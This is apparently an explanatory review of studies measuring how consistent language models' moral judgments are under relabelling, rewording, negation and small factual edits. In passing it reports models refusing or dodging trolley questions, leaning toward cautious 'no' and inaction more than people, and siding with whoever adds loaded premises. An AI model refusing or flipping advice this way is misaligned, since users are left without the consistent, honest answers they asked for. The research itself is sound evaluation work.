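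Renaming the options can change a model's choice. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave four open models up to 50,000 pairs of outcomes each, using scenarios from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the share of choices that changed ranged from 20% for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, to 53% for the smallest Llama model.

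Oh and Demberg used a temperature of 0.6, so part of this change is noise, but they did not report how often choices changed when the same prompt was repeated. Another of their edits, putting a double bar between sections of the prompt, changed 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices, so random variation probably accounts for no more than roughly that much. If so, the new labels explain at least another nine percentage points.

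A model may also choose an outcome by its position. Mistral-7B switched outcomes only 10% of the time when Oh and Demberg swapped the labels and left the outcomes in place, but 78% of the time when they swapped the outcomes. This pattern fits a preference for whichever outcome comes first. Oh and Demberg attribute it to a preference for one label, but a model that always picked "Case 1" would have switched outcomes whenever the labels changed places.

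Such habits can look like moral preferences. In Kazuhiro Takemoto's earlier study of the same scenarios, when group sizes were compared, the larger group appeared under "Case 1" three times as often as under "Case 2". A model that always picked the same label, regardless of content, would have seemed to base its choices on group size. Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance, and several of the apparent preferences disappeared.

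They also tested pairs that differed in only one respect. They counted a choice as changed unless Llama 3.1 70B chose the same way under the original prompt, an edited prompt, and the edited prompt with (A) and (B) labels. On average, 16% of choices between people and pets changed, as did 22% of choices between more and fewer people and 70% of choices between men and women. Random answers would change 75% of the time. The model may have had no preference between men and women, which many people would consider the right attitude, and answered inconsistently because it was forced to choose.

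The same model was much more consistent when one option killed people and the other killed nobody. On average, it chose correctly 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters. Still, it got only 65% of these easy cases right under all 16 versions of the prompt. For the real dilemmas, it made the same choice under all 16 versions only 13% of the time. Requiring 16 matching answers is strict, but failing 35% of the easy cases shows that layout can make a model answer wrongly even when the moral answer is obvious.

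### Tests from 2026

Newer models seem less sensitive to wording, though the evidence is thin. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Sai Sourabh Madur tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model answered in an "instant" mode, with little or no reasoning beforehand, and in a "thinking" mode, with three repeats in each. In both modes, every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases.

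Ten pairs are too few to measure a flip rate. A model that flips on one pair in five would still match on all ten about 11% of the time, so a perfect score does not rule out a flip rate that high. Together, the five models matched 48 times out of 50 in instant mode and 46 out of 50 in thinking mode, but these are not 50 independent tests, because all five were given the same ten pairs. Madur also wrote the scenarios alone, and many resembled famous cases that were probably in the models' training data. The models may have learned the standard answers to many wordings of those cases.

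Thinking did not noticeably make verdicts more stable when questions were reworded. Claude and DeepSeek each gave matching answers on all ten pairs in instant mode and on nine with thinking. The Reddit study likewise found that thinking helped little when the prompt format changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under three formats 69.2% of the time with extended thinking and 67.8% without. The rate was 61.3% for DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and 58.6% for V3. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that models most often rechecked their reasoning on the stories where their verdicts were least stable. The difficulty of those stories probably causes both, so this doesn't show that rechecking makes verdicts less stable.

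In Himmelreich's trolley experiment, GPT-4o's answers varied widely with the wording of the prompt. The original prompt named the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no. GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time. When Himmelreich described the scenario in full, it answered yes 100% of the time. When asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible", it answered yes 99% of the time, though that is a slightly different question, since an act can be permissible without being what one should do.

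Under the original wording, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of its replies, but it had not become opposed to pulling the lever. A study that counted only yes and no answers would miss most of this change, and one that counted every reply other than yes as a moral objection would misinterpret it. The model is still inconsistent in its willingness to judge, since the user gets a definite answer under one wording and none under another.

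Nokhiz and colleagues found much less consistency in smaller open models, such as Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each of which they told to reason within one ethical theory. Up to 78% of answer pairs were contradictory, but that was the highest rate for any combination of theory and scenario, and some rates were negligible. The three questions about each scenario raised slightly different moral tensions, and translating long answers into logic can introduce errors. The study tested logical coherence more than rewording, so its results don't conflict with Madur's.

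A model can also be consistent for a bad reason. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) distinguishes a verdict that stays the same when the options are reordered from one that stays the same when a user adds loaded premises. According to its subtitle, training models on moral arguments for which they assign the rewards themselves makes them "decisive but pliable". Such a model could pass every relabelling and reordering test and still side with whoever describes the situation.

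### Two studies from 2024 that disagreed

Early studies reached opposite conclusions, but they measured different things. Bonagiri and colleagues called even the best models morally inconsistent, while Moore and colleagues found large models about as consistent as people, or more so.

Bonagiri and colleagues gave 11 models five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions and collected their free-form answers. A language model then inferred a "rule of thumb" from each answer, such as that people should give money to the poor. The researchers converted the answers and rules into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and scored each model on how similar these were across paraphrases of the same question. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest, at 0.681.

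That score does not measure how often the model kept its verdict. It can fall when two answers condemn the same act for different reasons, or when one adds a caveat, even if the answers don't conflict. Some questions, such as when it is worth fighting a losing battle, didn't ask for a verdict. The scores also correlated at only 0.56 to 0.59 with human raters' judgments of whether pairs of answers meant the same thing. The sample included very small models, which lowered the overall results, though GPT-4 also scored just 0.641.

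Moore and colleagues gave models a fixed set of options and compared the probabilities models assigned to them across wordings. Their favorable conclusion applies to models with at least 34 billion parameters. When they allowed free-form answers and classified only the position taken, most models were somewhat less consistent than with fixed options. Answer format therefore explains some of the disagreement, but scoring positions instead of similarity of meaning probably explains more.

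Their comparison with people is the most direct one available of consistency under rewording, because 81 participants answered all the paraphrases of a question that the models also answered. But it favors the models, because a small shift that changes a model's answer hardly counts, while any change in a person's answer counts in full. Comparing only the final choices would be fairer, and could narrow the models' lead or reverse it.

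### People and models on one scale

Studies of repeated questions can at least use the same measure, the rate at which two answers to an identical question differ. For models asked three times, this rate is about two-thirds of the share of cases without a unanimous verdict. The figures for people come from the kidney and sacrificial-dilemma studies.

| Who answered | Questions | Two answers differ |
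|---|---|---|
| People | Easy kidney pairs | 1–2% |
| People | Hard kidney pairs | 17–20% |
| People, a week apart | Sacrificial dilemmas | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reddit dilemmas | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reddit dilemmas | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Reddit dilemmas | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Reddit dilemmas | 8.9% |
| Five models from 2026 | Madur's 100 scenarios | 0–5% |

Each of the models' figures lies either between people's figures for easy and hard questions or below both. These comparisons do not establish that the models are steadier. More than half of the Reddit verdicts blamed only the other party, which suggests that many of the stories were fairly clear, while researchers designed the hard kidney pairs to divide people. The Reddit models also chose from five verdicts, which allows more disagreement than a choice between two kidney patients. The 14% for the sacrificial dilemmas excludes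 answers that moved onto or off the midpoint.

The models' figures also depend on settings. A temperature of 1 would probably have raised the Reddit figures, and a temperature of 0 would have brought them close to zero. People in the dilemma study waited a week between answers, but a model has a comparable gap only if someone tests the same service again later. Himmelreich's nine-day comparison suggests that a delay can make a large difference.

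On dilemmas like those given to people, some models give the same answer every time and others change their answers often. Himmelreich also asked whether to push a person off a footbridge to stop the trolley. With the scenario described in full, GPT-4o never answered yes in 100 attempts. o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, answered yes 71% of the time, so two of its answers would differ about 41% of the time (2 × 0.71 × 0.29). People reversed their verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas 8–20% of the time, depending on the dilemma. The dilemmas were not identical, but a gap this wide makes it hard to claim that language models in general repeat their answers more reliably than people do.

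### Whether they waver on the same cases

People change their answers mostly when a choice is close, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that models behave similarly. But the cases that are close for people may not be the ones that are close for models. Moore and colleagues tested this more directly by asking people and models several related questions about each of a set of American political topics.

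Chat models and the 84 human participants were inconsistent about euthanasia and religious freedom, but consistent about women's rights and income inequality. On an inconsistency scale where completely changing sides scores about 0.46, Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. The questions were related but not equivalent, so some differences between answers are legitimate, and topics like euthanasia may allow more of them.

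Post-training seems to produce part of the resemblance. Before post-training, Llama 3 scored about 0.2 on euthanasia and 0.1 on women's rights, so its consistency varied less across topics. It was also more consistent on average, scoring 0.12, compared with 0.19 for the chat version and 0.29 for people. Post-training may pass on the raters' uncertainties, or it may make the model more confident, so that a change of side produces a large shift in probability instead of a small one. Moore and colleagues could not examine the post-training data, and their measure does not separate these explanations.

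In the self-driving car scenarios, the resemblance fails on age. People in the original Moral Machine experiment tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Llama 3.1 70B was fairly steady about species and group size, but its choices between young and old changed 59% of the time across prompts, not far below the 75% expected from random choice. The human preference is an average over many people, some of whom may also have wavered. Researchers would have to give the same people the same pairs twice to find out.

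## Negated questions, yes-or-no answers and the preference for inaction

Someone who would leave a work call to help a roommate should answer yes to "Do you leave the call?" and no to "Do you stay on the call?" Some chat models answer no to both. Many also favor inaction. People do too, but their choices change much less when the question is reversed.

### The same dilemmas for people and models

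In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and four chat models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). Nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought, and 13 were moral dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*).

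The models were more altruistic than people on the collective action problems. On the moral dilemmas, they usually favored inaction, and more strongly than people did. According to Dolan, this happened whether or not acting would break a moral rule. This matters because most moral rules forbid actions, so a model that simply followed rules could appear to prefer inaction.

A model that answers "no" to "Do you leave the call?" may prefer inaction, lean toward the word "no", or think that the call matters more. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the roommate example and adds a second version, in which the call hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate. Asking about both situations in both directions separates the three explanations:

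| Situation | Question | Prefers inaction | Leans toward "no" | Puts the call first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave to help? | No | No | No |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | Yes | No | Yes |
| With your roommate | Do you leave for the call? | No | No | Yes |
| With your roommate | Do you stay and help? | Yes | No | No |

Cheung and colleagues used reworded dilemmas in their second study, with 474 more people. The models again favored inaction more than people did. Most models also leaned toward "no", so their advice reversed when the question was reworded to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". In a third study, with 491 people, the models showed both biases again on everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. The researchers registered their plans for the second and third studies in advance.

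404 Media reports some of the effect sizes. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it didn't. On the Reddit dilemmas, the difference between "yes" and "no" versions of a question was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. The 33.7-point difference means that at least a third of that model's verdicts depended on which version it was asked.

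These averages could hide larger shifts in opposite directions, but that is true for both people and models. Both also answered the same dilemmas, so this comparison is fairer than most.

### What post-training may contribute

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause: the pretrained model, which had learned only from raw text; the chatbot made from it; and Centaur, a version with further training on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases.

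Centaur learned from the answers people gave in experiments. Those answers were not moral labels, but training on them makes Centaur more like a moral classifier than a chatbot. It did not acquire the yes-no bias, so learning from people's choices doesn't seem to be enough to produce one. Chatbot post-training relies instead on raters who judge how good a reply is. A cautious "no" can sound sensible whether the question is about leaving or staying, and a rater who sees only one of the questions cannot notice the contradiction. This mechanism is speculative, but it fits what Maier told Dolan. Maier thinks that people's ratings of replies are not enough to detect such biases, and that developers need to test for inconsistent answers directly.

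Results from one family of models are weak evidence for a general cause, and Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases "likely arise" from this training. Post-training might also reveal a bias instead of creating it. If a pretrained model's answers are close to random, a slight tendency to answer "no" is hard to detect, and it becomes obvious once training makes the answers more consistent.

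### Taking one question apart

A model that answers "no" too often could be responding to the word itself, to where it appears on the page, or to its meaning as a rejection of what the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these three factors independently. The study used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. It tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with different reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million separate prompts.

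Take the question of leaving the call. Huang's method is to ask whether the model approves of leaving and, separately, whether it opposes leaving. Half the prompts list the permitted answers as "yes or no" and half as "no or yes". An imaginary model might respond like this:

| Question | Answers listed as | Says "yes" | Supports leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of leaving? | Yes or no | 20% | 20% |
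| Do you oppose leaving? | Yes or no | 40% | 60% |
| Do you approve of leaving? | No or yes | 35% | 35% |
| Do you oppose leaving? | No or yes | 55% | 45% |

With "yes or no", support for leaving is 40 points lower when the question uses "approve" than when it uses "oppose" (20 − 60). With "no or yes", it is only 10 points lower (35 − 45). A bias toward the word "no" contributes equally to both gaps, while a bias toward the last option widens the first gap and narrows the second. The average of the two gaps therefore measures the word bias, which is 25 points toward "no". Half the difference between them measures the position bias, which is 15 points toward the last option. Both biases cancel out when support is averaged over all four prompts, which gives an estimate of 40% for the model's view.

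This still doesn't show whether the 25 points come from the word "no" or from a reluctance to affirm anything, because a yes-or-no answer always combines the two. Huang also asked for neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, then swapped the letters. Two questions, two ways of assigning the letters and two printing orders make eight prompts. If answers that *mean* "no" are still too common across all eight, the bias is toward the negative verdict rather than the word "no"; otherwise, it was toward the word.

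Huang measures each pull on a scale from −1 to +1, so the imaginary model's 25 points toward "no" would be −0.25. The table shows three models with reasoning turned off. Its "no or yes" column can be calculated from the word and position pulls.

| Model | Gap with "yes or no" | Gap with "no or yes" | Pull of the word | Pull of position | Pull of an affirmative verdict (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
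| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.49 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap of all 23 configurations, at −0.91, which means that only about one in 22 of its answers across both questions was "yes". Nearly all of this gap came from the word "no" and its position, because the model affirmed and denied about equally often when it answered with letters. Many of Sonnet 4.5's replies did not contain a readable answer, which left Huang with complete sets of prompts for fewer than half of the planned comparisons, so the exact sizes are less certain than they look. Haiku 4.5's bias almost disappears when the prompt says "no or yes", because the pull toward the last option then works against the pull toward "no".

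Sonnet 4.5 also shows that repeat stability is weak evidence of coherence. When Huang sent it identical prompts two weeks apart, 98.8% of its answers matched. Luna's answers matched only 85.6% of the time over three to fourteen days, though its yes-or-no answers were far more balanced than Sonnet 4.5's.

Someone who is neutral about leaving could truthfully answer "no" to both "approve" and "oppose", so the gap might reflect neutrality. Huang's test with letters is good evidence against this, because a neutral respondent would choose the letter for "no" both times, and Sonnet 4.5 did not.

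### A pull that comes and goes with the format

When the answer labels were letters, 71% of Luna's answers affirmed whatever the question asked, whether that meant approving or opposing (+0.42). An auditor who only reversed the question would miss this tendency. It appeared with every pair of labels for which Huang ran the full test and at every reasoning setting, though it was sometimes as small as +0.16.

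Huang describes Luna's lean toward affirming as concealed beneath the near-zero yes-or-no gap, but this may be misleading, because that gap already counts every affirmative answer. If Luna also leaned toward affirming in the yes-or-no format, something canceled the lean, such as an equally strong pull toward the word "no". Otherwise, the A and B labels themselves produced the lean. Either way, Luna's answers are nearly balanced when a user asks whether it approves or opposes, but not when a developer has it sort cases into A and B.

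The results also depend on how the question is reversed. Huang repeated the test in the style of Cheung and colleagues, who replaced the whole question (as in "leave" and "stay") instead of changing one verb. Luna's pull toward affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.13, indistinguishable from zero, and its yes-or-no answers showed a pull of −0.29 toward "no". The overall gap grew from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5. All three of these newer models therefore lean toward "no" on the kind of question that first revealed the yes-no bias.

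Reasoning before answering reduced some pulls but not others. It shrank Sonnet 4.5's yes-or-no gap by 0.70. Luna's pull toward affirming fell to +0.22 at the highest reasoning setting, but its yes-or-no gap hardly changed. Models also don't always reason when asked to. At the low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning on 99.1% of prompts.

### Ratings are steadier

Huang also had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was, for instance from 0 ("totally unacceptable") to 10 ("totally acceptable"). Twenty-four versions of the question varied the scale, its direction, the wording, and which course the model had to rate. Subtracting one course's rating from the other's gives a score between −1 and +1. The spread of scores across versions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, while the yes-or-no gaps reached 0.91. The model rated each course in a separate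 conversation, so it could not look back at earlier ratings to make them agree.

Results were similar when the models had to decide in their own words. Judge models from two different families classified 97.5% of 23,035 replies as clearly choosing one course of action. These choices agreed closely with the ratings (median correlation 0.87).

The model in Cheung and colleagues' study may have a stable preference between the two courses of action even though its answers flip, because yes-or-no answers may reflect that preference badly. The same model can look less consistent than people when it has to answer yes or no, but quite consistent when it gives ratings. Users who get opposite advice when they reverse the question still have a real problem, whatever causes it.

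Ordinary advice falls between these formats. Huang's free-text prompts asked open questions, such as "What would you do?" People often ask a chatbot a yes-or-no question, such as "Should I stay on the call?", and get several paragraphs back. Huang's open questions removed both the yes-or-no answer format and the proposed choice, so it is unclear whether those paragraphs would lean toward "no".

The pulls matter most when the model has no strong preference. Huang describes this with the formula

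*p* = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*),

where *p* is the chance of choosing a course, θ is the model's rating score for it, *m* is the strength of the pull, and *s* is how gradually the choices change as the rating changes. As in the Bradley-Terry model, σ turns any number into a probability. The sign is plus when the pull favors the course and minus when it works against it.

Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. A model with no preference (θ = 0) chooses the course 73% of the time when the pull favors it and 27% when the pull opposes it. For a model that strongly prefers the course (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. A test with only easy cases would therefore show almost no yes-no bias. Gemini 3 Flash had tiny gaps partly for this reason, since only three of the 18 dilemmas in the main comparison were close calls for it. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was also small with reasoning off, but 17 of the 18 were close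 calls for it, so its result is better evidence of consistency.

The formula also illustrates the second explanation of the Llama results. With the same *m* of 0.2 but an *s* of 2, a model with no preference would choose the course about 52% of the time in one direction and 48% in the other. This difference could easily be missed in a small study, but post-training that only made the answers more decisive would make it large.

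### "Should" and "should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman who cannot afford surgery for his daughter has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun ran each prompt 30 times.

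Agreeing with "should" and disagreeing with "should not" both counted as endorsing the act. Endorsement by the four smallest open models rose from 24% to 77% when the proposal contained "not". It rose from 25% to 34% for eight American commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% for the four models in the Chinese commercial group. A more complicated wording ("not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store") raised the small models' endorsement to 100%, but it changed more than the negation.

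The small models agreed with proposals worded with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time, so they rejected about three-quarters of both kinds. Elkins and Chun call this acquiescence, which usually means a tendency to agree, but these models mostly disagreed. They also suggest that such models overlook the word "not". In the robbery case, however, the small models agreed with "should" 52% of the time and with "should not" 0% of the time, so "not" had some effect.

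In a military case, they always agreed that a soldier should fire on a building and never agreed that the soldier should not. These answers are coherent, although Elkins and Chun present them as another case of ignoring the negation.

Anyone who thinks an act is permissible but not required can reject both "should" and "should not", though agreeing with both would be a contradiction. If either seat is fine, for example, you can deny that a passenger should take the window seat and also deny that they should not. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that rejecting "should not" does not imply "should", and they call their measure an upper bound on endorsement. Two annotators read 198 of the responses and found only one that treated the act as permissible but not required, so this attitude explains very little of the result.

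A bigger problem was that, of the 102 responses the measure counted as endorsements, the annotators found that 39 (38%) did not really endorse the act, and 25 of those gave reasons against it. The models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before giving their reasons, and the prompt did not explain what they were agreeing with. An answer of "disagree" to "He should not rob the store" may therefore express disagreement with robbery. This could also be why the American models, which agreed with "should rob" 40% of the time, agreed with "should not rob" only 2% of the time.

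With the annotators' corrections, estimated endorsement across all the models was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". The direction of this difference is uncertain because only about a quarter of the checked responses came from prompts without "not", but the correction removes the apparent surge in endorsement. The small models were still unreliable, since their reasoning conflicted with the stated decision in 32% of their checked responses. As in Huang's study, a forced one-word verdict did not reliably predict what the model wrote when it could answer at greater length.

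The American models' modest average also makes them look more coherent than they were, because large errors in opposite directions offset each other across dilemmas. They agreed too rarely with the two robbery proposals taken together. In the medical dilemmas, the commercial models as a group agreed too often, with "should" 41% of the time and with "should not" 93% of the time.

### Whether the lean is always toward "no"

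Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of content, an effect that earlier research put at about 10%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for the same tendency, using legal texts rather than moral dilemmas. In English, changing a neutral question such as "Valid or void?" to "Is this clause valid?" raised the number of answers for the second option by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

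Braun concludes that, in English, the models lean toward "no" whether it means agreeing or disagreeing, but the published counts do not support this for questions that ask whether the model disagrees. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid, yet Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often the model had chosen "void" or its equivalent in the neutral question. GPT-4o chose the first option, such as "valid", 2,129 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version, but answered "no" to the "disagree" version only 1,476 times. All five models answered "no" to that version less often than their neutral answers implied. They leaned toward rejecting whatever the question proposed, by saying "no" to "Is it valid?" and "yes" to "Do you disagree?"

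Results from all four studies fit on a common scale, which is the sum of the percentages of "yes" or "agree" answers to the two opposite questions, minus 100. A respondent who always answers "no" scores −100, one who always answers "yes" scores +100, and one who always gives opposite answers to the two questions scores 0.

| Study | Who answered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues, Reddit dilemmas | People | 4.6 (size only) |
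| Cheung and colleagues, Reddit dilemmas | Four chat models | 9.8 to 33.7 (size only) |
| Huang, "approve" and "oppose" | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −91 |
| Huang, "approve" and "oppose" | GPT-5.6-Luna | −8 |
| Elkins and Chun, "should" and "should not" | Four small open models | −54 |
| Elkins and Chun, "should" and "should not" | American commercial models | −8 |
| Elkins and Chun, "should" and "should not" | Chinese commercial models | +16 |
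| Braun, "agree" and "disagree" | GPT-4o | −2 |
| Braun, "agree" and "disagree" | Four open models | +20 to +30 |

Models often lean toward answering "no", but the size and even the direction of this bias depend on the model and the question, so a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Asking both a question and its negation and comparing the answers is more reliable, although a bias score near zero can still be an average of opposite errors.

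### Which of these biases come from people

Omission bias is the better candidate for a bias that models inherited from people. People show it in moral dilemmas and the models showed more of it, as one would expect if training copied and magnified a bias that most people share. But the pretrained version of Llama did not have a strong omission bias, even though it had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. If the bias came from people, it probably came through post-training, perhaps from raters who liked cautious advice. The word "amplified" also fits some of the results better than others, because on the questions about helping others, the models strongly preferred inaction while the participants had no such preference.

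Huang's ratings allow a rough check for a bias toward inaction in newer models, one that a tendency to answer "no" cannot distort. Five of the stories in the main comparison have "action" and "omission" versions, apparently according to whether serving the greater good means acting or leaving things as they are. A model biased toward inaction should rate the greater-good course higher in the omission version. For the assisted suicide story, all 23 configurations did so, by an average of 0.21 on the scale from −1 to +1. For three other stories, the average difference was between −0.01 and 0.06.

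The remaining dilemma, about an endowment, had a difference of 0.58. But when Huang rewrote its omission version so that the character had to sign a resolution, about three-quarters of the difference remained, so most of it must come from something in the story other than the character's inaction. On this evidence, newer models' preference for inaction is strong in some dilemmas and absent in others.

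The models do not appear to have picked up their yes-no bias from people. People in surveys tend to agree, whereas most of the models Cheung and colleagues tested leaned toward "no". People who answered the same dilemmas barely changed their choices when the question changed direction, and Centaur did not learn the bias from people's answers in experiments. But none of these studies tested the raters who helped train the chatbots, so we don't know how consistently those raters would answer such pairs of questions.

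Delphi was trained on opposing versions of each judgment, which suggests a possible remedy. Developers of chat models could have raters score the replies to a question and its reverse together, so that answering "no" to both would count as a mistake even if each reply sounded sensible on its own.

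## Treating like cases alike and different cases differently

A model that answers "wrong" to every moral question has a flip rate of zero, but it also keeps its verdict when the facts change enough to make the act harmless. A good test therefore pairs edits that should not change the verdict with edits that should.

One simple score is the share of verdicts that change after relevant edits minus the share that change after irrelevant ones. A model that always answers "wrong" scores 0 because its verdicts never change. A model that answers by coin toss also scores 0, because it changes half its verdicts after either kind of edit. If one model changes 80% of the verdicts it should change and 10% of those it shouldn't, while another changes 30% and 2%, the first scores 70 points and the second 28. Paraphrase tests would favor the second model because they measure only changes after irrelevant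 edits.

### Small edits that change the act

Earlier research had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's, which suggested that models might replace participants in some psychology studies. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made relevant edits to 30 of these scenarios, changing a few words, or even a single letter, so that each described a different act. They randomly assigned 374 American participants to rate either the originals or the edited versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They also asked four models for ratings, ten times each.

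| Original act | Edited act | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself | Paying debts before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
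| Taking a shortcut to win a marathon | Running on the course to win a marathon | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Setting traps to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini rated running a marathon to win as slightly worse than cheating in one. Across the 30 scenarios, edits that changed the meaning moved people's average rating across the midpoint eight times, but never moved GPT-4o-mini's across it. That would have been a perfect result if the edits had been paraphrases.

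| Who rated | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, edited | Correlation between own original and edited ratings | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

High correlations on the original scenarios are easy to achieve, because people found every original act clearly good or clearly bad. The published averages imply that a respondent who gave one fixed rating to all 16 good acts and another to all 14 bad ones would correlate with people at 0.99. If that respondent kept the same ratings after the edits, the correlation for the edited scenarios would be 0.52. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did about that well on the edited scenarios, so their agreement with people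 there may come entirely from cases where the edit didn't change whether people judged the act good or bad.

Llama and Centaur did somewhat better. Centaur had extra training on about 10 million human responses but matched people no better than Llama did, so that training evidently did not teach it which small changes matter to people.

Other studies have found that high correlations can hide large differences. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models' judgments of 60 situations correlated highly with those of 940 people but clearly differed in 52 of them. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) varied whether and where a physician reported fraud, and found that five models ranked the physician's moral character across these cases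 as people did. But the models portrayed whistleblowers as more helpful and less self-interested than people did.

Some of the edits by Schröder and colleagues produced absurd sentences, such as one about closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. People disagreed more about the edited scenarios, with the typical spread of their ratings rising from 1.6 to 2.2 points. Ratings for putting debts before children's food averaged −0.32 with a spread of 2.34, so some participants must have approved. A model could reasonably give a different answer from the average there, but treating an honest marathon runner as a cheat would be unreasonable, so the main finding doesn't depend on taking people's averages as the truth.

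The choice of models is a more serious limit. GPT-4o-mini, which the published tables label "GPT-4", was a small, cheap model, and all four models are now well behind the best. Neither of the 2026 comparisons with people tests a current model on the 30 pairs.

Schröder and colleagues think models generalize from similar text rather than similar meaning, so a familiar sentence with one word changed gets the same rating as the original. A model can agree with people on well-known cases either by reasoning about them or by reproducing its training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difficulty of telling these apart the "facsimile problem", a term from earlier work by Haas and colleagues. Edited cases help distinguish the two because the familiar answer is no longer right.

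Models do respond to many small edits. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote pairs of phrases that differ by one to three tokens (words or parts of words), such as comforting or mocking a crying child. In all 14 open models they studied, some with only about a billion parameters, they found components that shift the moral verdict when their output for one phrase is copied into the model's processing of the other. But these edits produce ordinary phrases, and models may fail mostly when an edit produces something people rarely write, which would fit Schröder and colleagues' explanation.

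### Which changes ought to matter

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how 22 models responded to contextual changes known to affect people. They began with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason. Different versions stated the benefit outright, described the victim's suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a relative. Nearly all the models responded to these changes by becoming more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

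People's judgments shifted by about as much as the models' did, but in response to different details. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the relative had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and the stated benefit (8.3). For most models, the stated benefit had the largest effect.

A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift its judgments on the same ones as people when the dilemmas were changed. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on only 35%, but OpenHermes followed people's shifts more closely for two of the three types of change. The survey was too small to establish much about individual models. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero, and only three of the 18 correlations that Sauter and Schirmer list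 for the best-aligned models reach that level.

It is also unclear whether people *should* respond to all three changes. Vivid screams may give readers no new information, in which case their response is a framing effect. Many people think we owe more to relatives than to strangers, but a strict utilitarian would deny that this justifies breaking a rule for a relative and not for a stranger. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than older ones. The smaller shifts could be an improvement for the screams and a defect for the relatives, but we can't tell by comparing the models with people.

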